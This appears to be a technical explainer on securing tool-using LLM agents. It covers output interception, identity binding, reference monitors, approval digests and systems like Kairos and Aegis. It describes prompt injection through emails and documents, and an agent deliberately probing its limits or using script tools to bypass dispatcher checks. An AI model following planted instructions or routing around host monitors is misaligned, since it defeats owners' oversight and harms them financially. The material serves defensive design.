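# Output interception and identity binding for tool-using LLM agents

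## The agent, the host and the tool call

Output interception and identity binding are two protections for software in which a large language model (LLM, a program trained to continue text) acts on the world through other programs. The host provides both. It is the trusted program that runs the model, receives its output and carries out the actions it requests. With output interception, the host holds every output until it has decided whether the output may take effect. With identity binding, the host identifies the calling agent by the channel the call arrives on, regardless of any identity given in the call. Engineers developed the underlying security ideas some fifty years ago for computers that many people shared, and most of them also apply to a machine that people share with language models.

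An agent is a language model that a host runs in a loop, so that the model can request an action, read the result and request another. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) uses a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any operation the host offers the model, such as a database query, a file write, an email or a payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in the public repositories of a single tool standard, with a growing share built to take actions rather than only look up information.

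### How text becomes action

A model only produces text. As Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, part of its Claude manual, "The model never runs anything on its own." Another program has to find any tool call in the text and carry it out.

Consider a shop with one host and two agents. The inbox agent may read mail and write notes. The payments agent may read orders and notes, and may issue refunds of up to $200 without a person's approval. An email arrives in which the sender asks for a $180 refund, to an account that is not the customer's. Suppose that the inbox agent puts the request into a note and that the payments agent then reads the note. What follows is the ordinary sequence for any tool call, much as OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's manual both lay it out:

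1. The host sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes.
2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and gives its arguments.
3. The host parses the call, which means that it splits the text into fields and compares them with the schema.
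4. The host decides whether to run the call.
5. The host runs the code behind the tool. Money leaves the shop.
6. The host adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either writes another call or finishes.

In step 2 the payments agent's model might write this:

```
{
  "id":    "call_0417",
  "name":  "issue_refund",
  "input": { "order": "5512", "amount": 180, "account": "(the one in the email)" }
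}
```

The three outer fields follow the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The `id` lets the host match the result to the request, `name` specifies the tool and `input` holds the arguments. The result goes back with the same `id`, some content (here perhaps "refund issued") and an error flag if something went wrong. No field identifies the agent that wrote the call. The model would fill in such a field itself, so the host has to get the agent's identity from another source.

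Nothing outside the host changes until step 5, when the host executes the call. Before then, the call is only text in memory, and the host could delete it without consequence. Aalto University's course text *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* calls this point the "execution boundary", and Surapani and colleagues build their whole review of agent authorization around the moment a call crosses it. They are right to count reads as well as writes, because a read can also disclose information. A web search, for example, sends its search terms to someone else's server.

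A host can get the order of steps 4 and 5 wrong, even though it seems obvious. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits the source code of agent hosts and reports possible faults, including a permission check placed after the action it should guard and a loader that runs an add-on's setup code before anything has checked the add-on. In both cases the programmer assumed that nothing could happen before the check, and the fix is to move the check earlier.

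The boundary can also lie on another company's servers. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval, code execution and tool search on its own servers, and the developer's program usually learns of a call only after it has finished. For those calls, the developer's program is not the host in the sense that matters here, because it never holds the request while the request is still only text.

### Who is asking, and may they?

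At step 4 the host needs both authentication, which establishes who is making the request, and authorization, which decides whether that requester may take the requested action. Both concern principals, which are people, organisations or programs whose authority a system can represent and limit. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the 1975 tutorial that established much of this vocabulary, Saltzer and Schroeder also call the principal the "unit of accountability", meaning that the system records actions under the principal's name.

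The shop, the customer and each of the two agents are principals. A grant is a stored record of what a principal may do to which resource and for how long. The payments agent has a grant that lets it issue refunds, but the sender of the email has no grant.

Either of the two steps can succeed while the other fails. The host may establish with certainty that a refund call came from the inbox agent, but it must still refuse the call because that agent has no grant for refunds. The reverse failure is worse. If the inbox agent can pass for the payments agent, the host will apply the wrong grant even if all the grants are correct.

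The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a protection to hold. For the shop's refunds, it includes the parser, the code that looks up grants, the file that stores them and the operating system underneath, but not the model. Pirch and colleagues make the same division by comparing agents with operating systems. The model corresponds to the user, whom the system does not trust, the host to the kernel (the core program that controls the machine), and tools to system calls (the fixed set of requests that ordinary programs can make to the kernel).

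The published standards also place this burden on the host. In the architecture of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, the host controls the connections and enforces security policy. The protocol's draft specification requires hosts to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but it also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. Whether a given product includes the consent step therefore depends on the host's developers and how well they implement it.

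There is some reason to worry about how secure hosts are. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about the source code of one host, OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people install on their own machines. They also point out that every part of such a program runs with the full privileges of the person who started it, so nothing inside the program contains a fault in any one part. The trusted computing base is therefore the entire program. This evidence concerns locally installed agents, and mostly a single project. A host that keeps its permission check in a separate, more privileged process would be better protected.

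### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, describes what a good check looks like. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them might be hostile. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The panel set three requirements, each given here with an example from the shop.

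- Nothing can tamper with the mechanism. (Neither agent has a tool that can write to the file holding the $200 limit.)
- Every access goes through it. (A refund that the host retries after a network failure meets the same check as the first attempt.)
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. (An engineer can read the one page of code that compares a refund with a grant.)

It follows from the second requirement that exempting programs from the check enlarges the trusted computing base. Anderson reasons that the exempt programs become part of the security mechanism, so they too must be tamper-proof and small.

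His example is a Honeywell machine of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write any device, a program had to go through the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not cover every access. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify. An agent host has the same defect if it has a careful permission check but also a large body of other code that can reach the payment system directly.

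Testing does not remove the size requirement. Anderson was sceptical of the "tiger teams" that organisations hired to break into their own systems. Every such team had succeeded when he wrote, but he argued that if a team found no flaws, the state of the system would still be unknown. Automated scanning helps only in part. Zhang and colleagues wrote two rule sets for agent hosts and tested them on 217 known faults that they had set aside. The better set found 75.1 per cent of the faults, against 13.8 per cent for a standard rule set in the same scanner. That is a large gain on their own benchmark, but it still leaves a quarter of the faults unfound. On live code, the rules also raised so many doubtful alarms that people had to do a lot of sorting by hand.

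Saltzer and Schroeder turned Anderson's second requirement into a general design principle, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The principle applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal operation, and they were skeptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the shop withdraws the payments agent's grant at noon, a refund the agent attempts at 12:01 has to fail, even though the agent issued a dozen that morning.

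Complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and Anderson's monitor assumes that the system has positively identified every user at all times. Without this identification, the system cannot apply a list of who may do what.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A monitor that meets all three requirements still allows the refund to go to the wrong person. The caller is the payments agent, which has a grant for refunds, and the $180 amount is within the $200 limit.

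*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this failure and illustrated it with what Hardy calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a system directory. The company gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

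Every check in that story ran and gave the answer its rule required. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The company gave it authority for the statistics, and the user gave it more authority by running it. The compiler had no way to state which authority it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program that one party causes to use authority granted by another. The payments agent fits this definition because the shop gave it the power to refund and a stranger chose the account.

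An agent is more exposed than the program in Hardy's example, which a user could misdirect only through the file name they supplied. An agent chooses its actions by reading, so any text that reaches the model can misdirect it. Prompt injection occurs when the model follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. Zhang and colleagues list retrieved documents and tool results among the places where such text can hide, and an inbox is especially vulnerable because anyone can write to it. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variety of the confused deputy problem because it lets content with no authority of its own direct actions under the user's authority.

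The underlying cause is that the model receives everything as one stretch of text. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used OpenClaw-type agents, including one built with security as a main aim, and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted material into the same context. The study excluded coding agents and centrally managed services, which run in more tightly controlled environments, so it does not show how those behave.

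### Why a rule in the prompt is not a check

Adding a line to the payments agent's prompt that tells it to refund only to the account on the order would probably help much of the time. OpenAI advises developers to use the prompt to describe when the model should and should not use each tool, which is sound advice for getting a model to behave well.

The rule fails each of Anderson's requirements for a protection. Nothing forces the model to consult it before writing a call. Later text, which may come from the person the rule should stop, can change how the model treats it. Pirch and colleagues found that the security guidance in agents' instruction files is vulnerable to this because only the model enforces it. And nobody can analyse a large model completely enough to show that it will always comply. The host also can't see a breach, because it receives a well-formed refund call identical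 to the one an honest request would have produced.

The host's code could enforce the same rule by comparing the account in the call with the account in the order record and refusing the call if they differ. This check takes a few lines and gives the same result whatever the note contained. It may be better still not to let the model choose the account. OpenAI recommends that the model not fill in arguments the developer already knows. In its example, if the program already has the order number, the refund tool should have no field for it. The shop could remove the account field for the same reason. Its current grant names only an agent, an operation and a dollar limit, so it neither checks the account nor stops the model from choosing it.

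### Three agents, one call

A host sees calls, not reasons, and the same refund call can come from agents in quite different conditions.

The first possibility is an unintentional error. The payments agent might misread an order number, or issue a refund twice because the first result was slow to arrive. A malformed call is usually easy to fix, because the host can return an error message and the model usually tries again. Anthropic says Claude typically makes two or three corrected attempts when an argument is missing. A refund on the wrong order is harder to catch because the call is still well-formed.

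Prompt injection is different because an adversary chooses part of the agent's input, so inputs that would seldom occur by chance are no longer rare. If some phrasing makes the model approve a refund it should refuse, the sender of the email has a motive to look for it and can send as many emails as the inbox will accept.

An agent may also work against its limits with no outsider involved, producing outputs meant to get past the host. The closest parallel in the older literature is Anderson's malicious user, who is authorized to use the system and writes programs to subvert it from inside. The agent sees each refusal in its context and can adjust its next attempt. It can also try a path that no honest agent would have a reason to use, so tamper-proofing and the absence of exemptions matter most against this kind of agent. Anderson complained that the designers of the commercial systems of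 his day had considered only accidents, so their controls protected only against accidents. He saw little chance of adding the missing protection afterwards.

The host cannot determine from the call which of these agents wrote it, so it is prudent to build the check for the last one and apply the same limits to the other two. How much protection this gives depends on the limits. The shop's rule caps the size of a single refund at $200 but not the number of refunds, so twenty calls for $180 each would all pass and cost the shop $3,600. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and name the lack of bounds on such totals as one of the two main gaps in existing systems.

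## What output interception is and what it can enforce

In output interception, the host holds every output of an agent, and no output has an effect until the host releases it. An effect is any change or disclosure outside the agent's own temporary state, such as a refund, a file saved in the owner's folder or a web search. Scratch files that vanish with the session are not effects, so the host can ignore them. Any limit the shop sets on a single refund or a day's total works only if the host applies it before the money leaves, which interception makes possible.

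The definition covers when an output takes effect, but not which outputs the host should release. A host that held every refund for a millisecond and then released them all would satisfy the definition without protecting anyone. Interception gives the host a chance to decide whether to release an output, but does not ensure that it decides well.

Logging happens too late to count as interception. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) notes that the usual monitoring products for LLM applications record a tool call only once the program has attempted it. A log would help the shop find the $180 refund and perhaps recover the money, but only after the refund had gone out.

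Content filtering checks text. It might scan incoming email for phrases typical of prompt injection, or the model's output for abuse. The refund call contains an order number, an amount and an account, none of which looks suspicious as text. The call is wrong because the account isn't the customer's, and the host can discover this only by working out what the call would do.

Isolation limits where an agent's effects can go. The host runs the agent in a closed environment, often a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), with connections to only a few outside systems. But a payments agent that can reach only the payment system can still refund the wrong account. Interception still depends on isolation, because an agent with an unguarded network connection could send data without going through the host. According to *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), isolation determines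 where a monitor can stop an effect but not which effects it should stop.

### Replies, reads and calls that cannot wait

A plain reply to the user is a disclosure, even though it involves no tool. If the inbox agent includes one customer's address in a reply to another, the damage is done when the words appear. Under the definition, the host must hold replies too, which is awkward for products that display text as the model writes it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes applying enforcement to each piece of a streamed reply before its release, so that the host can keep back the piece that would complete a forbidden match. Hempel and colleagues instead exempt replies to the person who set the task. That is reasonable if this person owns all the data and is the only reader, but much less so if another program reads the reply and acts on it.

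A read that changes nothing can still be an effect if it discloses information. Reading a local copy inside the agent's environment discloses nothing, but fetching a web page discloses the address and anything the agent has put into it, so the host has to hold the request. Reads may also be checked because the result may contain text that misleads the model. The monitor in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore decides on every read from an untrusted source as well as on every request. A check made for that reason guards the agent's input, so strictly speaking it goes beyond output interception.

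Sometimes the agent needs a result before it can continue, as when the payments agent looks up an order to see how much the customer paid. If the host holds such a call, it must also pause the agent until it reaches a decision. Pausing satisfies the definition and only adds delay. An email call returns only "sent", so the host can give the agent a provisional answer, let it continue, and decide on the email later.

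### The procedure

The host can handle a tool call in about a dozen lines:

```
handle(channel, output):
    caller = agent the host has assigned to this channel
    call   = parse(output)                  # finished output only
    tool   = registry.find(call.name)
    if parsing failed or tool is unknown:
        return error("not executed")
    action   = resolve(tool, call.input)    # the actual file, order or account
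    decision = decide(caller, action, history)
    record(caller, action, decision)
    if decision is not ALLOW:               # a timeout counts as a refusal
        return error("refused, not executed")
    result = execute(action)                # the resolved action, never call.input
    record(caller, action, result)
    return result
```

*tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026) describes a similar loop. It is a draft that an independent inventor submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard, and it is useful mainly for its details. Das requires the host to wait for the finished call because models deliver their output piece by piece, so an amount of 180 may first appear as 1, then 18. If the model writes several calls at once, the host must decide on each one separately, so that permission for a search does not also cover a payment requested alongside it.

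The `resolve` step is needed because a name in a call may not refer to what it appears to. A symbolic link, for example, is a file name that leads to a different file. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a practitioners' report of approval dialogs that showed one location while the program followed a link to another. The programmers had assumed that the displayed name and the affected file were the same. The fix is to look up the actual file first and use that result for the check, the dialog and the execution.

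For the same reason, `execute` receives the resolved action and not the model's original text. If the tool parsed the text again, the result might differ from the action that was checked. State can also change between two calls. For example, a balance might change after an agent checks it with one call and before the agent spends it with the next. To address this, *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses a language model to label risky pairs of tools in advance, then replaces each pair at run time with a single tool that does both steps.

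The host records its decision before it executes anything, so that a crash halfway through leaves evidence that a refund may have gone out. Records also help when a model reports on calls it never made. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the host signs a receipt for every call with a key the model cannot read. If the model refers to a call that never ran, no valid receipt exists for it.

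Finally, the host has to tell the agent when it refuses a call. If it returned nothing, or a false success, the payments agent might tell a customer that the money was on its way. Refusals need not make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small Python checks raised the share of tasks completed on one benchmark, because the blocked calls would have silently corrupted the database and made the tasks unrecoverable. It is harder to decide how much a refusal should explain, because a detailed reason helps an honest agent correct itself but also helps a hostile one plan its next attempt. The agent in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* learns only whether the monitor allowed the call.

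### Tying an approval to one call

`decide` may have to ask a person to approve a call. The approval is then separate from the call, so the call that runs may not be the one the person approved. Suppose the shop's owner approves a refund and the host stores only the fact that she approved something in this session. The agent's next refund, to a different account, would pass because of the earlier approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten programs that run agents and found that this kind of weakness was common. In four of the eight programs where they could test for it, the call could still be changed between approval and execution.

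The repair is to attach the approval to a digest of the call. A digest is a short value of fixed length that a public procedure computes from some data, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same value. The host first puts the call into a canonical form, because the same call can list its fields in a different order or with different spacing. It then computes

```
h = SHA-256( canonical( caller, tool, resolved arguments, session ) )
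```

where SHA-256 is a standard digest procedure. The approval contains `h`, an expiry time and a random number that makes this approval unique. Just before execution the host recomputes the digest from the call it is about to run. If the result differs from `h` by a single bit, the approval does not apply.

The European Commission's 2018 technical standards for payments require something similar. The code a customer uses to confirm a remote payment must depend on the amount and the payee, and changing either makes it invalid.

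A matching digest doesn't prevent repetition. Twenty identical refunds of $180 have the same digest, so each approval must also work only once. The host has to check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step, or two copies of the call arriving together could both pass. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, issues one-use permits this way, and even a failed call uses up its permit. This is strict but sensible, since a payment that times out may still have gone through.

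Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that follows these rules and ran 27,108 scripted trials on it, plus 609 attack cases from a public benchmark. The gateway stopped substituted and repeated calls, while approvals that weren't tied to the call let them through every time. Those results follow almost directly from the design, so they mainly confirm that the code works. A more informative test varied what the approver sees. When 15 language models acted as approvers and read the agent's own description of each call, they caught 30 per cent of the attacks. When trusted code produced the description from the call itself, they caught 98 per cent, though they also refused 16 per cent of harmless calls that resembled attacks. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how well the shop's owner would do.

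A digest covers the call but not the circumstances in which someone approved it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The digest still matches because the payment call has not changed, but the approval is no longer valid. Bhadane and colleagues propose storing the facts on which an approval rests and checking them again at execution. In a replay of 42 scripted cases, 15 approvals later became invalid. The system held 14 of the affected actions in time and had to compensate for one that had already taken effect. The researchers wrote both the cases and the rules, and they present the replay as an illustration, not as evidence of how the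 method performs in a real business.

### Which rules a host can enforce

Even a host that follows the procedure perfectly cannot enforce every rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules to the effect that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

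```
σ breaks the rule  ⇒  σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that
                      every run that starts with σ′ breaks the rule
```

The proof relies on the monitor's limited information. The monitor observes only one run, so the rule must be one that each run satisfies or breaks by itself. It has no information about future steps, so it must stop a run that breaks the rule so far, even if later steps would have made the run comply. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

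"No refund above $200" is a safety property. So is "no more than $1,000 in refunds per day", provided the host keeps a running total. That rule would have stopped the series of $180 refunds at the sixth, which would have brought the total to $1,080. Schneider's example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file, which requires the monitor to record only whether a read has occurred.

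"Every customer eventually receives a confirmation" is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation could still arrive later. Rules about information flow are not safety properties either. Whether a reply reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, but the monitor observes only what the agent did write. In practice, a monitor enforces a stricter rule, such as the one against sending after reading, which also blocks some harmless messages.

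A host can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, but it can't enforce every safety property. For example, a rule that a deadline must not pass is a safety property, but a host can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing.

A monitor can enforce more if it has options beyond allowing and stopping. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed edit automata, monitors that can also suppress an action and insert it later. They required such a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule. (Without transparency, blocking everything would count as perfect enforcement.) They proved that edit automata can enforce strictly more than safety properties.

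A host that can hold calls can enforce the rule that a confirmation must follow every refund. It holds the refund until the agent has written the confirmation, then releases both in order. If the agent never writes one, no money leaves. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses nearly the same example to show the limits of a host that must decide on each call as it arrives. If that host releases the refund, the confirmation may never follow, and if it refuses, it blocks runs in which the confirmation was about to come. Letting the host hold calls widens the class of rules it can enforce, but Ray proves that letting it rewrite them does not.

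Waiting provides the extra power only for effects whose results the agent can do without for a while. If the payments agent needs the refund's transaction number to write the confirmation, it cannot continue while the refund is held.

All these results assume that the host can tell whether an action breaks the rule. It can compare an amount with $200, but a rule such as "never email personal data to an unapproved address" requires a judge to assess the text, and every judge makes mistakes. Ray shows that the information available to a judge fixes the best possible trade-off between missed violations and wrongly blocked calls, and that no extra layer using the same information can improve on it.

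### Kairos: holding an effect until the evidence arrives

Kairos, the system that Hempel and colleagues built for coding agents, puts the option of waiting into practice. The whole agent runs inside a small virtual machine, and the monitor sits outside it on the host. For each effect the monitor considers everything that has happened so far and chooses one of three responses:

```
decision(trace so far, next effect) ∈ { release, refuse, defer }
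```

Their example shows why the third response is useful. An agent is setting up a software project by following a web guide, and one step is to install a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing the script would break ordinary work, but releasing it may leave something harmful in the project. Kairos defers the decision and keeps the script in a holding area while the agent continues. When the agent saves a version, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The monitor refuses that request, and there is now good reason to discard the script, which has never left the holding area.

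Kairos holds different kinds of effects in different ways. File writes go into a separate layer that only the agent can see, and the monitor later merges the layer into the real folder or deletes it. Network requests that would change something wait at a proxy (a program that relays traffic), while the agent receives a stand-in reply. Kairos cannot defer requests that fetch content, because the agent needs the real reply, so the monitor decides whether to allow them before sending them. The agent's actions after a deferral may depend on a stand-in reply or an unconfirmed file, so Kairos holds their effects together with the first and approves or refuses them as a group. If it refuses a group, it has to tell the agent, because undoing the file writes does not remove them from the agent's memory.

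The monitor refuses an effect if an explicit rule forbids it. Otherwise, it releases the effect if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a command, came from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It defers all other effects to what Hempel and colleagues call a decision oracle. This can be a person, but in their tests it was a second language model that compared the effect with the user's task. The oracle cannot overturn the monitor's refusals.

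The design gives three guarantees, which the authors group under the name confinement:

1. Every effect that leaves the environment passes the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

Together these amount to output interception as defined above, with the exception for replies to the user. They hold even if the agent is hostile and the oracle decides badly. They assume that the monitored channels are the only ways out, that the host, the virtual machine and the monitor work correctly, and that the company running the model does not cooperate with an attacker. The last assumption is needed because Kairos logs the traffic to that company but does not hold it. An operator who runs the model inside the environment can drop this assumption.

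Confinement does not ensure that the monitor releases the right effects. The only evidence on this comes from measurements, mainly on AgentDojo, the standard public benchmark for prompt injection through material an agent reads. AgentDojo simulates four groups of applications, including banking and travel, with 97 user tasks and 629 cases with an instruction planted in that material. The table shows the results of Hempel and colleagues with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, as the agent. The detector is a classifier that checks tool results for planted instructions. Progent limits tool calls with a policy that a language model derives from the user's task, and CaMeL turns the task into a fixed program before the agent starts.

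| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Detector | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, strict | no measurable change from 2.7% | 42.7% | 34.7% |

In the strict setting, the monitor refuses everything it would otherwise defer. Attack success stays about the same, but the number of completed tasks falls by half. So on this benchmark, the fixed policy provides the protection, while deferral and the oracle let the agent complete tasks that the policy alone would block.

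These figures come from AgentDojo, whose tools are simulations, so an adapter passed the simulated calls to the monitor and the virtual machine was not used. Each configuration ran once, and the 2.4-point lead over the undefended agent amounts to only two or three tasks. More importantly, the paper acknowledges that no existing benchmark includes attacks made up of individually legitimate steps. The script in the project folder is such an attack, so nobody has yet measured the case that best justifies deferral.

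Results on two related benchmarks were less favourable. Against an attacker that rewrote its text over six rounds, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4 per cent without a defence. That attacker could see only whether it had succeeded, and one that knew the oracle would probably do better. The attacks succeeded on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's. On longer, open-ended tasks, Kairos completed 37.1 per cent under attack, compared with 55.5 per cent for the undefended agent. Much of the loss came from tasks where the agent had to continue past several held effects.

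The delay is small. A cycle of five file operations took 9.62 milliseconds longer, or about 1.9 milliseconds per operation, and each network request took about 1.2 milliseconds longer. For 10,000 file operations this comes to

```
10,000 × 1.9 ms = 19,000 ms = 19 seconds
```

A user would notice the 19 seconds if a large installation touched all those files at once, but would hardly notice them spread over an afternoon's work. The figure excludes the oracle, whose calls increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) by 17.7 per cent in ordinary runs and 33.6 per cent under attack.

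### Aegis: blocking at the tool call

Aegis, the system of Yuan and colleagues, is simpler and easier to add to an existing product. It modifies the libraries a program uses to call a model. When a tool call arrives, the modified library sends it to a separate checking service and waits. The service collects all the text in the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of known attacks, applies any rules the operator has written and returns allow, block or pending. A pending call goes to a person, and the agent stops until that person decides or five minutes pass. Because the agent is stopped, Aegis doesn't get the later evidence that Kairos waits for while its agent keeps working.

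Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set its developers had put together, and it wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them ordinary database queries containing a suspicious-looking "or". The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call. Blocking 48 known attacks is weak evidence that Aegis would block new ones, as the paper acknowledges. Its patterns look for attacks on databases, files and command lines. A $180 refund to the wrong account may not match any of them, so the shop would have to write its own rule to catch it.

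Aegis covers only the calls that pass through the modified libraries. If the agent writes a script that contacts the payment system directly, Aegis does not intercept the request, whereas Kairos handles it like any other. However, Aegis receives a call named `issue_refund` with labelled arguments, while Kairos in normal use receives only a network request.

### The inbox agent asks for a refund

Suppose the email misleads the inbox agent itself, and the agent writes the refund call directly instead of passing on a note. The call is well-formed, so the host can parse it. The host has never listed `issue_refund` among the inbox agent's tools, but a model can write any tool name, and the lookup succeeds because the host has code for the payments agent to use this tool. The host then finds order 5512 and the account the customer paid from.

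At `decide`, the host knows from the channel that the caller is the inbox agent. That agent has no grant for refunds, so the host refuses without having to consider the amount, the account or whether the email was honest. It records the attempt and returns this:

```
{
  "id":      "call_0418",
  "error":   true,
  "content": "Refused. Nothing was executed."
}
```

No money has moved, though the inbox agent can still put the same request into a note for the payments agent.

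## Where the host intercepts and what it sees from there

The host could refuse the inbox agent's refund because the request arrived as a call named `issue_refund`. Suppose the shop also gives that agent a tool that runs short scripts, so it can sort its notes. The agent could then write a script that contacts the payment provider directly. The host would receive a call named `run_script` with code as its argument, and no rule about refunds would apply to it.

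Whether the host can still stop the refund depends on where it checks. The check can be in one tool's code or in the dispatcher, the part of the host that receives every tool call and passes it to the right tool. It can be at the operating-system boundary, where a program has to make a system call to the kernel before it can open a file, start another program or use the network. Or it can run in a separate protected machine that carries all traffic into and out of the agent's machine.

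| Place of the check | Visible to the monitor | Not visible | What must work correctly | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one tool | That tool's arguments and the data it handles | The same effect produced by another tool | The tool, and every other tool with the same reach | Little per call, but developers repeat the work for each tool |
| Tool dispatcher | The name and arguments of every call, and the calls before it | What a script or a tool's own code does once it runs | The host program and the code of every tool | Microseconds to milliseconds per call |
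| Operating-system boundary | Every file, process and network operation, including those of scripts | The purpose of an operation, and usually the content of encrypted traffic | The kernel and the monitor | Milliseconds at start-up for fixed rules, seconds whenever a model has to judge |
| Separate protected machine | Every file and network request that leaves the agent's machine | The purpose of a request, and computation inside the agent's machine | The second machine, the processor and its firmware, but not the agent's kernel | A second virtual machine, slower large transfers and suitable hardware |

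### Purpose or coverage

A host that checks calls at the dispatcher sees them in the shop's own terms, such as a $180 refund for order 5512 to a specific account. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes this kind of check between the agent's tool client and the system behind the tool. A connector translates each call into a principal, an action, and the records and fields involved, so that a rule can refer to an order rather than a string of characters.

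*NOMOS* (2026) compiles a written policy into rules and runs such a check on each call in microseconds, without querying a model. It uses only facts from real tool results and from the user, so the payments agent's own claim that a customer had changed accounts would not affect the decision.

The dispatcher loses most of this advantage once a tool can run arbitrary commands. One policy in *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for monitoring agents, forbids uploading any copy of a server list unless the agent has since rewritten the copy. The engine can follow each copy if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files. With one general command-line tool, each event is a line of command text, and the policy can only approximate this rule.

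A monitor at the operating-system boundary, by contrast, receives every file and network operation, even from a script that another script started, but not the reason for any of them. The inbox agent's scripted refund would appear as a connection to an internet address followed by encrypted data, and so would a legitimate order lookup at the same provider.

*AgentKernel* (2026) argues that neither inspecting tool calls nor monitoring system calls is enough alone. A tool whose arguments pass inspection can still start other programs or open files outside its declared purpose. At the system-call level, a file write that follows from legitimate reasoning is identical to one that follows from a false entry in the agent's memory. The paper proposes that the host first judge the tool call and list what the tool should need, then install that list in the kernel before the tool's process starts.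 For an order lookup, the kernel might allow a connection to the order database and nothing else. This works best when the list is short. A tool that can run arbitrary scripts needs a long list, so the kernel permits much that the task doesn't require.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes the difficulty to missing layers. On an ordinary computer, the operating system controls which folders a browser may write to, and the browser controls which cookies go to which website, so each rule is enforced by the layer that has the information it requires. An agent turns a general instruction directly into a low-level action, with no layer in between to enforce a rule about refunds. The shop can add that layer by giving the agent `issue_refund` but not `run_script`.

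Moving the dispatcher's check into the kernel protects it from the agent, but does not by itself make every path go through it. *Governed MCP* (2026) places a gateway for tool calls in the kernel and reports that 43 of 59 paths go through it. It also discloses six system-call paths that do not yet go through the gateway. A claim of complete mediation means little without such a count, but few descriptions of agent hosts include one.

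### Checks that belong to a single tool

A check inside one tool has the most information about that tool's work but covers only that tool. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) examined how far such checks extend in three terminal coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged mode, in which the kernel runs. The title refers to the paper's argument that whatever a model outputs runs, by default, with the full authority of the person who started the agent.

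Li and colleagues began with operating-system textbooks and listed 116 mechanisms in 19 groups, from file handling to system clocks. They then looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation, agents' source code and the research literature. Starting from the textbooks let them record what agents lack altogether, which a list of known attacks would not reveal. They judged that 11 mechanisms had carried over with essentially the same meaning and that 65 had no counterpart. They classed another 26 as "degraded", meaning that the function exists but its protection depends on the model following instructions or on a check that another path bypasses. They consider this the most dangerous condition because the system appears protected. Only four of the 11 intact mechanisms are protections, and all four act at the boundary between the agent and the machine it runs on.

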